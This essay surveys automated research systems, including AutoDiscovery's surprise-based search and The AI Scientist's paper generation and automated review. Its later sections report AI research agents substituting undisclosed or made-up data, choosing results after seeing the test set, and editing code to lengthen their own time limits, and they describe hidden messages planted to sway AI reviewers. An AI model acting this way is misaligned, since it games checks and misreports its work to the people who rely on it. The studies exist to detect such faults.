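A single experiment can involve both kinds of task, one after the other. *Accelerating Quantum Materials Characterization* (Ratcliff, 2026) describes software for a neutron spectrometer that studies spin waves, which are ripples in a crystal's magnetic order. The instrument measures one combination of momentum and energy at a time, and most combinations show almost no signal. The software must first find the signal, then identify which equation for the magnetic forces explains it, and then estimate how strong those forces are.

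In simulations of the search for the signal, random sampling, coarse grids and general-purpose mapping methods all reached the required accuracy more reliably, and with fewer measurements, than a planner that used the physics. Accuracy was measured by error over the whole map, much as in the test that Dubova and her co-authors used. Once the software had found the signal, the physics-based planner needed fewer than ten measurements to favour one of two equations by an estimated 100 to 1. Ratcliff concludes that no single rule should control the whole experiment. His system starts with general-purpose mapping and later switches to the physics-based planner.

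The planner could also go wrong even when the right equation was on its list. If a false equation took an early lead, the planner kept measuring bright regions, which sharpened its estimates for that equation, and neglected the dim regions that could have refuted it. Ratcliff calls this "algorithmic myopia". His remedy was to reserve a few measurements for trying to refute the leading equation. With two candidate equations, measuring where they disagreed most was enough. With more than two, a rule that compared only the top two could miss the decisive measurement, which separated the leader from an equation further down the list.

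### Information gain inside a false hypothesis space

The problem is harder when none of the theories being considered is true. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system choosing experiments by expected information gain may then never run the one experiment that would expose its mistake.

Their proof concerns two experiments with normally distributed noise, and a farm can stand in for them. A program assumes that a fertiliser changes yields by some unknown amount in wet soil and has no effect at all in dry soil. It is right about wet soil. In dry soil, however, the fertiliser harms the crop. Before each trial the program asks how much it expects to learn about the unknown amount. For a plot in wet soil the answer is

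½ × log₂(1 + v/σ²) bits,

where v is the variance that expresses its remaining uncertainty and σ² is the variance of the noise. If both start at 1, the first wet plot promises half a bit. After 99 wet plots v has fallen to 0.01, and the next one promises only 0.007 bits. But a dry plot promises exactly zero, because the program is already certain of the effect there. It therefore always chooses wet soil.

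The program becomes steadily more confident and never detects its error. A misfit check like CARTOGRAPH's would not help, because the assumptions fit every measurement the program takes. If the program stopped once the gain became too small to justify another trial, it would have a precise estimate but still be wrong about dry soil. Someone who chose the soil by coin toss would reach a dry plot after two trials on average.

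This is the best theoretical case for some randomness in the choice of experiments, but it does not show how much is needed. The theory-driven agents in Dubova's simulation chose experiments at random 10% of the time and still did worse than agents that always chose at random.

Disagreement between theories similarly fails to reveal errors that all the theories share. If every candidate theory of a reaction's speed assumes that the speed keeps rising with concentration, the theories may come to agree closely even though none of them can describe a reaction whose speed levels off.

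### Choosing the experiment and the revision together

Ma and colleagues built a system that looks for such omissions. It starts with a family of equations and a set of permitted edits, such as adding a term that levels off, an outside force, a delay, a hidden variable or a distortion in the measuring instrument. In each round it pairs each of 16 edits with 32 experiments, and scores every pair by how poorly the existing family would fit the results if the edit were right.

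The scoring rule requires one setting of the family's parameters to account for all the experiments in a design. Suppose the existing family holds that two experiments have the same average result, whatever that is, while an edit predicts that the averages differ by two standard deviations of noise. Neither experiment alone can count against the family, because the family can adopt whatever average turns up. If the system devotes a share w of its runs to one experiment and the rest to the other, the score is

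J = 2w(1 − w).

It is zero if all the runs go to one experiment and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when they are evenly divided.

A high score only leads the system to run the experiment. To decide whether to revise the theory, the system compares forecasts based on the edit, made before each result is seen, with the best fit that the existing family can achieve in hindsight. It rejects the family once the forecasts have given the data at least 40 times the probability that the best fit gives them. The threshold rises to 120 for the next family and keeps rising, which limits the chance of ever rejecting an adequate family to at most 5%, however often the system checks. The test is cautious because it lets the existing family be fitted in hindsight. If the family is rejected but no edit is supported, the system reports that its library is insufficient.

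The researchers tested it on 400 simulated systems, each with a mechanism missing from the starting equations. Each method could run up to 32 experiments. Exact recovery means the method found the missing mechanism.

| Method | Exact recovery | Experiments used | Models fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread experiments evenly | 47.0% | 30.9 | 38 |
| Follow disagreement between candidates | 57.8% | 28.7 | 41 |
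| Revise when prediction errors are large | 62.0% | 25.1 | 45 |
| Start with a much larger library | 77.0% | 26.8 | 422 |
| Same test, but choose edits and experiments separately | 79.5% | 21.6 | 68 |
| Choose edits and experiments together | 89.5% | 18.7 | 46 |

Even coverage, the nearest thing here to random choice, came last. It also had the largest prediction error under new conditions, so the reversal of Dubova's ranking isn't due only to grading on exact recovery. A likelier reason is that the edits included the missing mechanism, which an experiment aimed at the right edit could reveal quickly. Much of the gap between joint choice and following disagreement probably comes from the test for revising a theory, since a method that used the same test but made the choices separately reached 79.5%. Joint choice accounts for the last ten points. Starting with every possible mechanism in the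 library was less successful than revising a small library, and required fitting about nine times as many models.

Joint choice also outperformed separate choice on systems from outside the benchmark. It raised recovery from 57.1% to 69.8% on 63 systems from one public collection of equations, and from 60.0% to 73.3% on 60 systems from another. In simulated physics worlds, joint choice succeeded in 42 of 55 trials and separate choice in 34.

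Ma and colleagues also ran 200 cases in which no permitted edit could express the missing mechanism, such as a system that switches abruptly between two modes. Joint choice correctly reported an insufficient library in 88% of these cases and endorsed a false theory in 5.5%. Evenly spread experiments led to a correct report in only 42%. Breadth alone was a poor way to detect a missing mechanism, at least with so few experiments.

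The system had been trained on 2,000 simulated problems with known missing mechanisms. Without that training, recovery fell to 78.8%. A laboratory in a new field has no such collection of solved problems, and its researchers may not know which kinds of edit to permit. If the mechanism lies outside the permitted edits, the system can at best report that its library is insufficient, and a person must work out what to add.

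## AutoDiscovery: searching for results that surprise the model

AutoDiscovery starts with a table of data and picks its own questions, whereas people chose the question, or type of question, for the systems described so far. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, built it with the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Its objective is Bayesian surprise, which measures how far a result shifts the model's beliefs. Itti and Baldi used this measure in 2005 to study human attention.

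In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for using surprise in science. The first is that a change of belief can be defined exactly, whereas scientists disagree so much about what is interesting that a program would struggle to imitate their judgement. The second is a 2023 study by Shi and Evans, who found that improbable combinations of ideas tend to have more impact.

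### From a dataset to a reward

The user supplies a dataset and a description of it. A language model proposes a statistical analysis and predicts its outcome in a sentence, which becomes the hypothesis. For a health survey, the hypothesis might be that people with higher incomes have a lower body-mass index. The model then writes Python code for the analysis, and the system runs it. In further calls, the model interprets the output and checks that the code followed the plan.

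Before the model sees the result, the system asks it n times whether the hypothesis is true. The answers vary because the model generates its text partly at random. The system counts the yes answers, k, then adds the result to the prompt, asks n more times and counts again, m. It turns the counts into two Beta distributions, which spread belief over every probability from 0 to 1:

prior = Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

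posterior = Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + (n − k) + (n − m)).

The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). In the 2025 version, the reward for the hypothesis is 1 if the two means lie on opposite sides of 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose n is 10 and eight of the model's answers beforehand are yes. The prior is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. If only one answer is yes afterwards, the posterior is Beta(10, 12), the mean falls to 0.45, and the hypothesis receives the reward. If three answers are yes afterwards, the posterior is Beta(12, 10), the mean falls to 0.55, and the hypothesis receives nothing. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 2.4 nats in the first case and 1.3 in the second, so belief changed considerably in both.

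A mean of exactly 0.5 counts as a crossing, so two yes answers afterwards would also have been enough. The more firmly the model answers at first, the more nearly unanimous its second set of answers must be. If its first answers split five to five, any change, even to six yes answers out of ten, earns the full reward.

The answers in the second set are all based on the same result, so asking 30 times instead of 10 measures the model's opinion more precisely but adds no evidence about the world.

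### Following the surprises

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. To create a new one, it picks an existing hypothesis and shows the language model every experiment on the path that led there. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs, to choose where to grow the tree. Each branch has the score

surprises in the branch / visits to the branch + C × √(2 ln(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch).

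The first term is larger for branches that have produced surprises more often. The second is larger for branches that the system has rarely tried, and the constant C sets its weight. Suppose C is 1 and the parent has had 45 visits. A branch with 12 surprises in 40 visits scores 0.30 + 0.44 = 0.74, while one with a single surprise in five visits scores 0.20 + 1.23 = 1.43. The system tries the second branch next, although it has produced surprises less often.

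Agarwal and colleagues tested this search on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses per run. They compared it with four alternatives, including independent proposals and a greedy search that always extends the best branch. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29% more distinct surprises than the alternatives and came first on 17 of the datasets. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at greater length, the greedy search did equally well.

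### What people thought of the findings

A better search only finds more of whatever the reward measures. To see whether the reward measures anything people care about, the researchers replaced Bayesian surprise with three simpler rewards. They asked the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and used the share of yes answers to each question as the reward. People then rated the hypotheses from all four versions.

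| Reward used in the search | Findings that surprised the raters | Interest (0 to 1) | Usefulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked if surprising | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked if interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked if useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The difference in surprise is very large, and the 95% confidence interval for the highest figure is only 63% to 71%. Measuring changes in the model's answers worked far better than asking the model what is surprising. But ratings of interest and usefulness barely differed. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that both concepts are too vague to guide a search. Another possible explanation is that selecting for surprise doesn't make findings more interesting or useful.

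The raters, whom the paper calls domain experts, were recruited online and had a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject, but they did not need to know the dataset's field. They typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. The paper gives the number of hypotheses as more than 500 in one place and 1,620 in another. Three people rated each hypothesis, and 3 × 540 is 1,620, so the larger figure is probably the number of ratings. The overall 67% also can't be a simple average of the figures for raters with low, medium and high familiarity (64%, 66% and 62%), because it is higher than all three. Given these inconsistencies, the result is best reported as about two-thirds.

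Raters were asked how strongly they believed each hypothesis, but not for their reaction to the result. The researchers must therefore have inferred surprise from a mismatch between a rater's belief and the system's finding. Such a mismatch would count as a surprise even if the rater was right and the finding was wrong.

### Revisions in 2026

In February 2026 the researchers revised most of the scoring in a changelog added to the paper. Yes-or-no answers had exaggerated the model's confidence, because a model that moderately favours yes may answer yes almost every time. The model now chooses among five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true", scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and it may decline to comment. The reward is now proportional to the change in the mean. The ten-sample case that ended at 0.55 would receive about 70% as much reward as the one that ended at 0.45, instead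 of none.

The researchers use an experiment to explain why they kept the formula that combines the two sets of answers. GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.96 to the statement that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. When they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answers dropped to 0.51, as if its initial estimate had no weight. The formula gives 0.74.

### A model that knows less finds more

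Bayesian surprise depends on what the model already believes, so a model that has never learned a textbook fact can be rewarded for finding it in the data, though a better-informed model would not be. Agarwal and colleagues accept this as a simplification, and expect the frontier of models' knowledge to approach the frontier of human knowledge.

Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) reports that, in breast cancer data, the system found that patients with mutations in the gene PIK3CA had mutations in the gene TP53 less often than chance would predict. The model's mean belief in this hypothesis rose from 0.50 to 0.82. The oncologists found the signal striking, but the result did not contradict the model's prior, because a prior of 0.50 favours neither outcome.

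Unlike a proper scoring rule, Bayesian surprise doesn't reward a model for reporting its beliefs honestly. A model trained to maximise it would learn to report the opposite of what it expected, then change its answer. AutoDiscovery avoids this by using the reward only to guide the search, but the search can still drift towards topics where the model's judgments are poor.

AutoDiscovery also asks the model for each prior without telling it what the run has already found, so one finding can surprise the model repeatedly in slightly different forms. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured this by putting the 25 most similar earlier findings into the prompt before asking for the prior. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell from 85 to 53. This is a net drop, because the earlier findings sometimes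 misled the model and created new surprises. Human experts judged that earlier findings were relevant to 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

Rewarding only surprises that survived this update did not produce more of them, so the researchers had to change how the system picks hypotheses. It now skips hypotheses if earlier findings have already changed the model's belief about them, prefers those unlike any it has tested, and removes duplicates. Together these changes produced about 31% more surprises by the stricter measure, though removing duplicates alone accounted for roughly half the gain.

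### Why reversals attract errors

Suppose a model holds 1,000 beliefs, of which 900 are right, and each test gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. The tests will contradict 45 of the 900 right beliefs and 95 of the 100 wrong ones. That makes 140 reversals, of which 45, or 32%, are false. The other 860 results contain five errors, so a system that collects reversals collects 45 of the 50 errors.

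This problem gets worse as the model becomes better informed. If 990 of the 1,000 beliefs were right, 84% of the reversals would be false, because few wrong beliefs would be left to correct and the tests would still produce errors.

The 5% figure is also optimistic. In AutoDiscovery's runs, a surprise more often meant that the model had predicted an effect and the analysis did not find it than the reverse. Analyses of small datasets can easily miss real effects, and one example in the 2025 paper tests for an interaction between education and brain pathology in just 80 people. If the 1,000 beliefs all predict effects, and tests detect a real effect 80% of the time, a common target when planning a study, the tests will wrongly contradict 180 of the 900 correct beliefs, and 65% of the reversals will be false.

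Two annotators from Agarwal and colleagues' research team examined 175 hypotheses, all from one dataset, and judged 98.6% of the experiments valid and 98.0% of the programs faithful to the plan. Careless code therefore seems rare, but a correct program running a suitable test will still sometimes produce false results by chance, and the example above assumes such tests. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the model sometimes invents attributes the data do not contain, which can lead to spurious findings.

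The posterior formula offers some protection, because overturning a firm prior takes near-unanimous answers. But it accounts for the test's reliability only through the model's reading of the output.

Expected information gain is the average Bayesian surprise over an experiment's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If a belief is held at 90% and a test of it errs 5% of the time, the expected gain is 0.30 bits. A confirmation would produce 0.12 bits of surprise and a contradiction 1.40 bits. A planner using expected gain gives every such test the same score, which already accounts for the error rate. AutoDiscovery scores experiments after they have run, so it favours branches where contradictions occurred, including those that occurred by chance. But it doesn't need a list of possible results with their probabilities, which nobody could write down for an open-ended search.

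A reasoner who applied Bayes' rule would not be misled by the contradiction. Her confidence in the original belief would fall from 90% to 32%, which equals the share of false reversals in the first example. The risk is reporting the reversal as a discovery without mentioning the 32% chance that the original belief is true.

### Retesting the surprises

Replication would remove most of the false reversals. If the system repeated all 140 tests on fresh data, again with a 5% error rate, about two of the 45 false reversals would survive, along with about 90 of the 95 true ones. The share of reversals that are false would fall from 32% to 2.4%.

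A correction for multiple testing deals with a related problem. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026)

 gives the arithmetic: when no effect is real, the expected number of false positives is the number of tests times the error rate. For a run of 500 hypotheses and a 5% threshold, that is 25. The correction used in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among those a system reports. It ranks the results by p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if there were no effect. It then finds the largest k for which

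kth smallest p-value ≤ k × target rate / number of tests,

and accepts the first k results. With 500 tests and a target of 10%, the limit is 0.0002 for the top result and 0.004 for the twentieth.

The correction has to apply to the surprises themselves. In the example, 50 of the 1,000 conclusions are false, so the full set already meets a 10% target even though a third of the reversals are wrong. The system should also retest the reversals on data that wasn't used to select them.

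In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a procedure of this kind on programs that use language models to look for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models. Without a correction, 40 to 95% of the reported patterns were false. The researchers then used half of each program's budget to find patterns and half to retest them on fresh outputs, and applied a variant of the correction that remains valid when hypotheses are related. This brought the false discovery rate close to the 10% target, but the programs made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. The programs could request new outputs whenever they needed them, but a medical dataset has a fixed number of patients, so researchers must hold some back for retesting or find a second dataset.

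AutoDiscovery's reward does not encourage this retesting. Once the system updates its beliefs, a successful replication is unsurprising, and the step that removes duplicates would discard the repeated hypothesis anyway. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their 2026 version may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting. Replication therefore needs its own budget, separate from the reward.

### A finding about lobular breast cancer

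Ai2 opened AutoDiscovery to outside researchers in February 2026, and by the end of May they had used it to generate more than 46,000 hypotheses. Ai2's *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery* describes a hypothesis from Sanchaita Hazra, an economist studying how academics edit AI-written text. The system found that authors with doctorates changed such text more than those with lower degrees. Hazra had not been looking for this result, and later confirmed it independently.

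The most thoroughly tested case concerns invasive lobular carcinoma, which makes up about 15% of breast cancers in the United States. In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, Majumder, Linak and colleagues first ran AutoDiscovery without guidance on a public dataset of 1,097 patients. It tested 100 hypotheses, and the team judged none of the findings clinically useful. An oncologist then spent about four hours commenting on 26 of them, and the system used her comments in a second run of 500 hypotheses.

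The researchers examined the 13 hypotheses in which the model's belief had risen most. The third was that lobular tumours express two immune checkpoint genes more strongly than the more common ductal tumours. These genes are linked to the targets of some immunotherapies, and doctors had considered lobular tumours poor candidates for such treatment. The result went against medical consensus, so the surprise wasn't only due to a gap in the model's knowledge, though the researchers cite earlier studies that had suggested something similar.

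They looked for the same difference in a second group of patients, with 74 lobular and 696 ductal tumours. They found a small difference, with median expression of 5.54 against 5.48 for one gene (p = 0.034) and 5.51 against 5.45 for the other (p = 0.032). Both results pass the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for two tests at 5%, but fail the stricter Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value of 0.025 or less.

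The team also found more immune cells carrying one of the checkpoint proteins in 12 lobular tumours than in normal breast tissue. This supports the idea that the immune system is active in lobular tumours. It can't confirm that the immune system is more active in them than in ductal tumours, because the laboratory comparison included no ductal tumours.

In GeekWire's *AI turns up a promising finding in cancer data*, the researchers caution that the results do not prove immunotherapy would work in these patients. Majumder and colleagues expect some of the system's other surprising hypotheses to be wrong and say they lacked the resources to check them all. According to Ai2 (2026), the cancer centre is now installing AutoDiscovery to search its own protected patient data. If prices match those of the public-data study, each hypothesis there would cost about 20 cents to generate and test. An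 expert needs about ten minutes to review one, so unchecked surprises could accumulate quickly.

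## The AI Scientist: optimising papers for a reviewer's score

AutoDiscovery gives its users a list of findings to check, while The AI Scientist writes a complete research paper, which a second program then reviews. It works in machine learning, where the experiments are computer programs, and a project typically takes from several hours to more than 15 hours. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built it with university researchers.

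### Three versions of the story

*The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced the first version of the system. According to Sakana AI, the team gave the system working code to start from, such as a small program that trains a language model, and it proposed variations, tested them and wrote a paper. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a later version that writes its own starting code and uses a model that can read images to improve its figures. In March 2026, *Nature* published Lu, Lu and colleagues' *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, which covers both versions.

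A user names a research area, and a language model proposes ideas for it. The system searches a database of papers and discards ideas that are too close to published work. It then gets a simple experiment working, tunes the settings, carries out the main research plan, and removes components one at a time to see which matter. At each of these stages, it builds a tree of program versions. It then writes up the results in a conference template and searches the literature for citations. Finally, the Automated Reviewer, which is also a language model, writes five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

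### Where each score acts

The review score comes after the paper is finished, and earlier steps use other criteria. In the version built on supplied code, the model grades its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility when choosing a question. During the later version's experiments, another model decides which program to develop next based on performance figures, training curves and plots. Lu and colleagues used review scores to compare language models and computing budgets, so the scores influence how people configure the system and could also influence which papers they keep.

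The system's instructions nevertheless include publication as a goal. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the paper's preprint, prints the prompts, one of which requests proposals that could lead to papers at top conferences. Another instructs the model to find the biggest problem with an experiment, but never to criticise a lack of statistical rigour, because a later step will deal with that. The system does later repeat experiments with different random seeds, but by then it may already have chosen a program because of one lucky run.

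### How well the reviewer agrees with people

Lu and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer's decisions with those of the ICLR conference. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and a separate set from 2025 that the model could not have seen in training. Their human benchmark was a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
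|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. A coin toss would score 50%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the program reviews papers about as well as people, though they note that the two conferences receive different papers.

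But the program and the human committee make opposite errors. The committee rejected many papers that the other committee accepted, while the program accepts about half of the papers that a conference rejected. This leniency matters when a machine can produce papers cheaply. Suppose that 5 of every 100 generated papers deserve acceptance. At the 2025 error rates, the program would accept about 4 of those and 49 of the other 95, so only 8% of the papers it accepted would deserve it. At the human committee's error rates, 16 undeserving papers would be accepted.

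The program gave higher scores to papers written with newer language models, and the models' release dates accounted for about half of the variation in scores. More computing also raised the scores. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the research will keep improving. They may be right, but newer models also write more convincingly, and the review score combines the quality of the research with the persuasiveness of the writing.

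### What human reviewers accepted

The team submitted three generated papers to a workshop at ICLR in 2025, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and ranked in the top 45% of submissions. It reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that had failed to work. The other two fell short of the threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the successful paper, but the team withdrew it, as it had planned to do with any paper that passed.

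The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If three ordinary submissions each had a 70% chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time. The team had also filtered the output by hand at each stage, keeping work that fitted the topic, ran correctly and had the right format. Lu and colleagues reply that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, along with others, at a greater total cost. They are right, but this means the experiment shows that the system can write an acceptable workshop paper. It doesn't measure how often the system does so. The team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

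### The best of a hundred papers

A user could also generate 100 papers and submit the one with the highest review score. This score would overstate the paper's quality even if the reviewer had no bias, because the paper is probably better than average but chance probably raised its score too.

Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reviewer adds random error of the same size. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so

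best score ≈ 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5.

Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a high score:

true quality of the winner ≈ 3.5 / 2 ≈ 1.8.

Choosing by score still helped, because a paper picked at random would have an average quality of 0, but half of the apparent improvement is luck. With 1,000 papers, the best score would rise to 4.6 and the winner's true quality to 2.3, so the score would overstate quality by more. AutoDiscovery collects false surprises for much the same reason.

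Averaging reviews helps if their errors are independent. With five such reviews per paper, the best of 100 would score 2.7 and have a true quality of 2.3. The Automated Reviewer combines five reviews, but the same model writes them all, so they probably share many errors. If that model gave higher scores to confident prose, for example, averaging would not remove the bias, and selection would favour confidently written papers.

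### Four pitfalls under controlled conditions

Selection can also inflate results within a single project, if a system tries many methods and reports the one that did best. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested for this and three other faults in version 2 of the AI Scientist and in Agent Laboratory, another open-source system. They invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. In the task, a program must sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

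**Choosing easy benchmarks.** The researchers offered 20 datasets in five levels of difficulty, gave them random names to hide the levels, and asked each system to choose four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. When the AI Scientist could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18.0% when it could not. Seeing high previous scores therefore seems to have led it to choose easier datasets.

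To test whether the AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory trained on test data, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. This limited the accuracy possible without training on those labels to about 80% or 70%. Neither system used the test data during training, but the AI Scientist reported accuracy above the limit in five of its 20 runs, including three at 100%. It had replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory also replaced the dataset in two runs and disclosed neither replacement.

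**Choosing a flattering metric.** The task came with two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, and the researchers corrupted the test labels so that one measure looked worse. Neither system consistently favoured the better-looking number. When the instructions listed one particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it looked worse. The AI Scientist reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead. This looks more like carelessness than cheating, but a reader of the paper would still get the wrong measure.

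**Choosing results after seeing the test.** Machine-learning researchers normally develop a method on training data, compare versions on validation data, and use the test data once, at the end. For each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues asked each system to select one of five candidate experiments, which ranked in the same order on all three kinds of data. Then they reversed only the test results, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. They ran 200 trials in each condition.

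| Candidate selected | AI Scientist, original | AI Scientist, test reversed | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, test reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

The AI Scientist selected the worst candidate about half the time once that candidate had the best test score. If it had ignored the test results, it would have chosen the same way in both conditions.

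A good test result is evidence that a method works, and the test set here was twice the size of the validation set, so giving it some weight is defensible. The harm comes from then reporting the same result as if it were an independent check. Suppose 100 methods are all 80% accurate and make independent errors. The best score would be about 89% on a test set of 100 examples and about 81% on one of 10,000. The inflation is therefore worst when the test set is small, and a reader who sees only the best result can't tell how many methods were tried.

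### Logging every trial

Luo and colleagues propose that developers log every trial, and that journals and conferences require these logs, along with the code, for any paper an AI system produces. To test the idea, they built an automated auditor from a language model. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and they inserted the rarer faults by hand.

The auditor was right 51.4% of the time when it saw only the paper, no better than guessing, and 74.0% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. Its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70.0% for selection after seeing the test, and from 45.5% to 80.0% for leaked test data. The faults that matter may not be visible in the manuscript, so any objective based on reading it, including the Automated Reviewer's score, can miss them.

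The auditor also raised false alarms on 30% of sound projects. If one project in ten had a fault, only about 22% of the auditor's warnings would be correct, so a person would still have to check them. Logs are useful even without an auditor, because they show how many attempts a system made, and readers need that number to judge how much to discount the best result. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose that AI systems also register each hypothesis in a public repository before testing it, which they point out would take only one automated call.

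### Reward hacking

The AI Scientist's developers also found that, when an experiment ran too long, the system sometimes edited the code to extend its time limit instead of making the experiment faster. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collect 26 cases of unexpected behaviour from across machine learning, many of which involve reward hacking. They distinguish gaming the score from breaking limits the designers meant to impose. Extending a time limit is an example of the second. They also describe a cleaning robot that might hide things in the wrong cupboards if its designers rewarded it for reducing visible clutter.

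A research system graded by a language model can exploit the grader by writing text that influences it. Luo and colleagues note that human researchers have already hidden messages in their papers to win favourable reviews from AI reviewers, with some success. They did not test whether AI research systems do this. A system could do so without intending to deceive, because if it keeps whatever scores well, it would keep such a trick once one appeared. Once the problem is noticed, developers can change the objective, a repair that SAGA tries to automate.

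### Asking people who know the answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. The submissions' original authors, rather than automated or anonymous reviewers, then graded what the agents produced.

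The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may be hard on a rival answer to their own question. But these authors had spent months on the problems and knew where a plausible approach would fail, which an ordinary reviewer might not know. The result suggests that running experiments competently is no longer the main obstacle.

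### Twelve models with similar ideas

The AI Scientist checks whether an idea is already in the literature, but not whether other copies of the system are about to propose it. Bisht and colleagues examined this problem in what they call the hypothesis hivemind experiment. They gave 12 models from four companies the full text of 50 materials science papers and 52 biology papers, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. Each model answered ten times per paper.

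They converted the answers into vectors that represent meaning and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. For materials science, answers from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. For biology, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76. The researchers also estimated that, in materials science, ten answers from one model contained 2.9 distinct hypotheses, while ten answers from ten models contained only 3.6.

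Some similarity is inevitable because all the answers extend the same paper, and these figures don't show how much human scientists would have differed. Bisht and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences causes the similarity by rewarding familiar answers, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Whatever the cause, using several models does little to increase variety. The similarity also casts doubt on review by language models, since a reviewer with the same tendencies as the writer may favour the same ideas.

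### Good fits and wrong measurements

Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026), in *SciResearch-Eval*, tested whether nine language models notice that their tools are wrong. They did not test the AI Scientist. Each model had to measure the thermal properties of a simulated plate, including how well it conducts heat. The model received the results of one heating experiment, could design four more, and had a simulator to fit to the data. For each property, it had to give a range it was 95% sure contained the true value.

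In 38 of the 93 tasks, the simulator lacked some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate. At their default settings, seven of the models gave ranges that contained the true value only 20% to 62% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the figure was 94%, and for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 it was 99%. In one practice task, the plate's conductivity rose with temperature but the simulator treated it as constant. Claude Opus 5.5 heated the plate strongly in every experiment and put the conductivity between 0.80 and 1.75, which missed the true room-temperature value of 0.70. Astra added experiments with gentler heating, in which the simulator was nearly right, and reported 0.68 to 0.72.

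The models' fits to the data looked excellent even when the reported properties were wrong. The current Claude models and Astra also predicted a further measurement within their stated range in every task with missing physics. A reviewer who judged by fit or by that prediction would therefore have passed most of the wrong answers. Asking for a correct explanation would not have solved the problem either, because even when Opus named the missing effect, its ranges contained the true value only 77% of the time.

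Telling the Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges made no difference, but more reasoning did. Opus reached 97% this way, though it wrote about 13 times as much text. Weston and colleagues scored the ranges with a proper scoring rule, which penalises both needless width and misplaced confidence. They could measure all this because they had set the true values themselves, whereas a reviewer of an open question doesn't know the true values.

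### Whether human science works the same way

Lu and colleagues defend peer review as perhaps the "ultimate and fairest test" of their system, because human scientists face it too. Editors, funders and hiring committees rely on the opinions of peers, and scientists choose projects with those opinions in mind. The NeurIPS experiment showed that reviewers are unreliable, yet science makes progress. If a noisy score is good enough to guide people, it is probably of some use for guiding a machine too.

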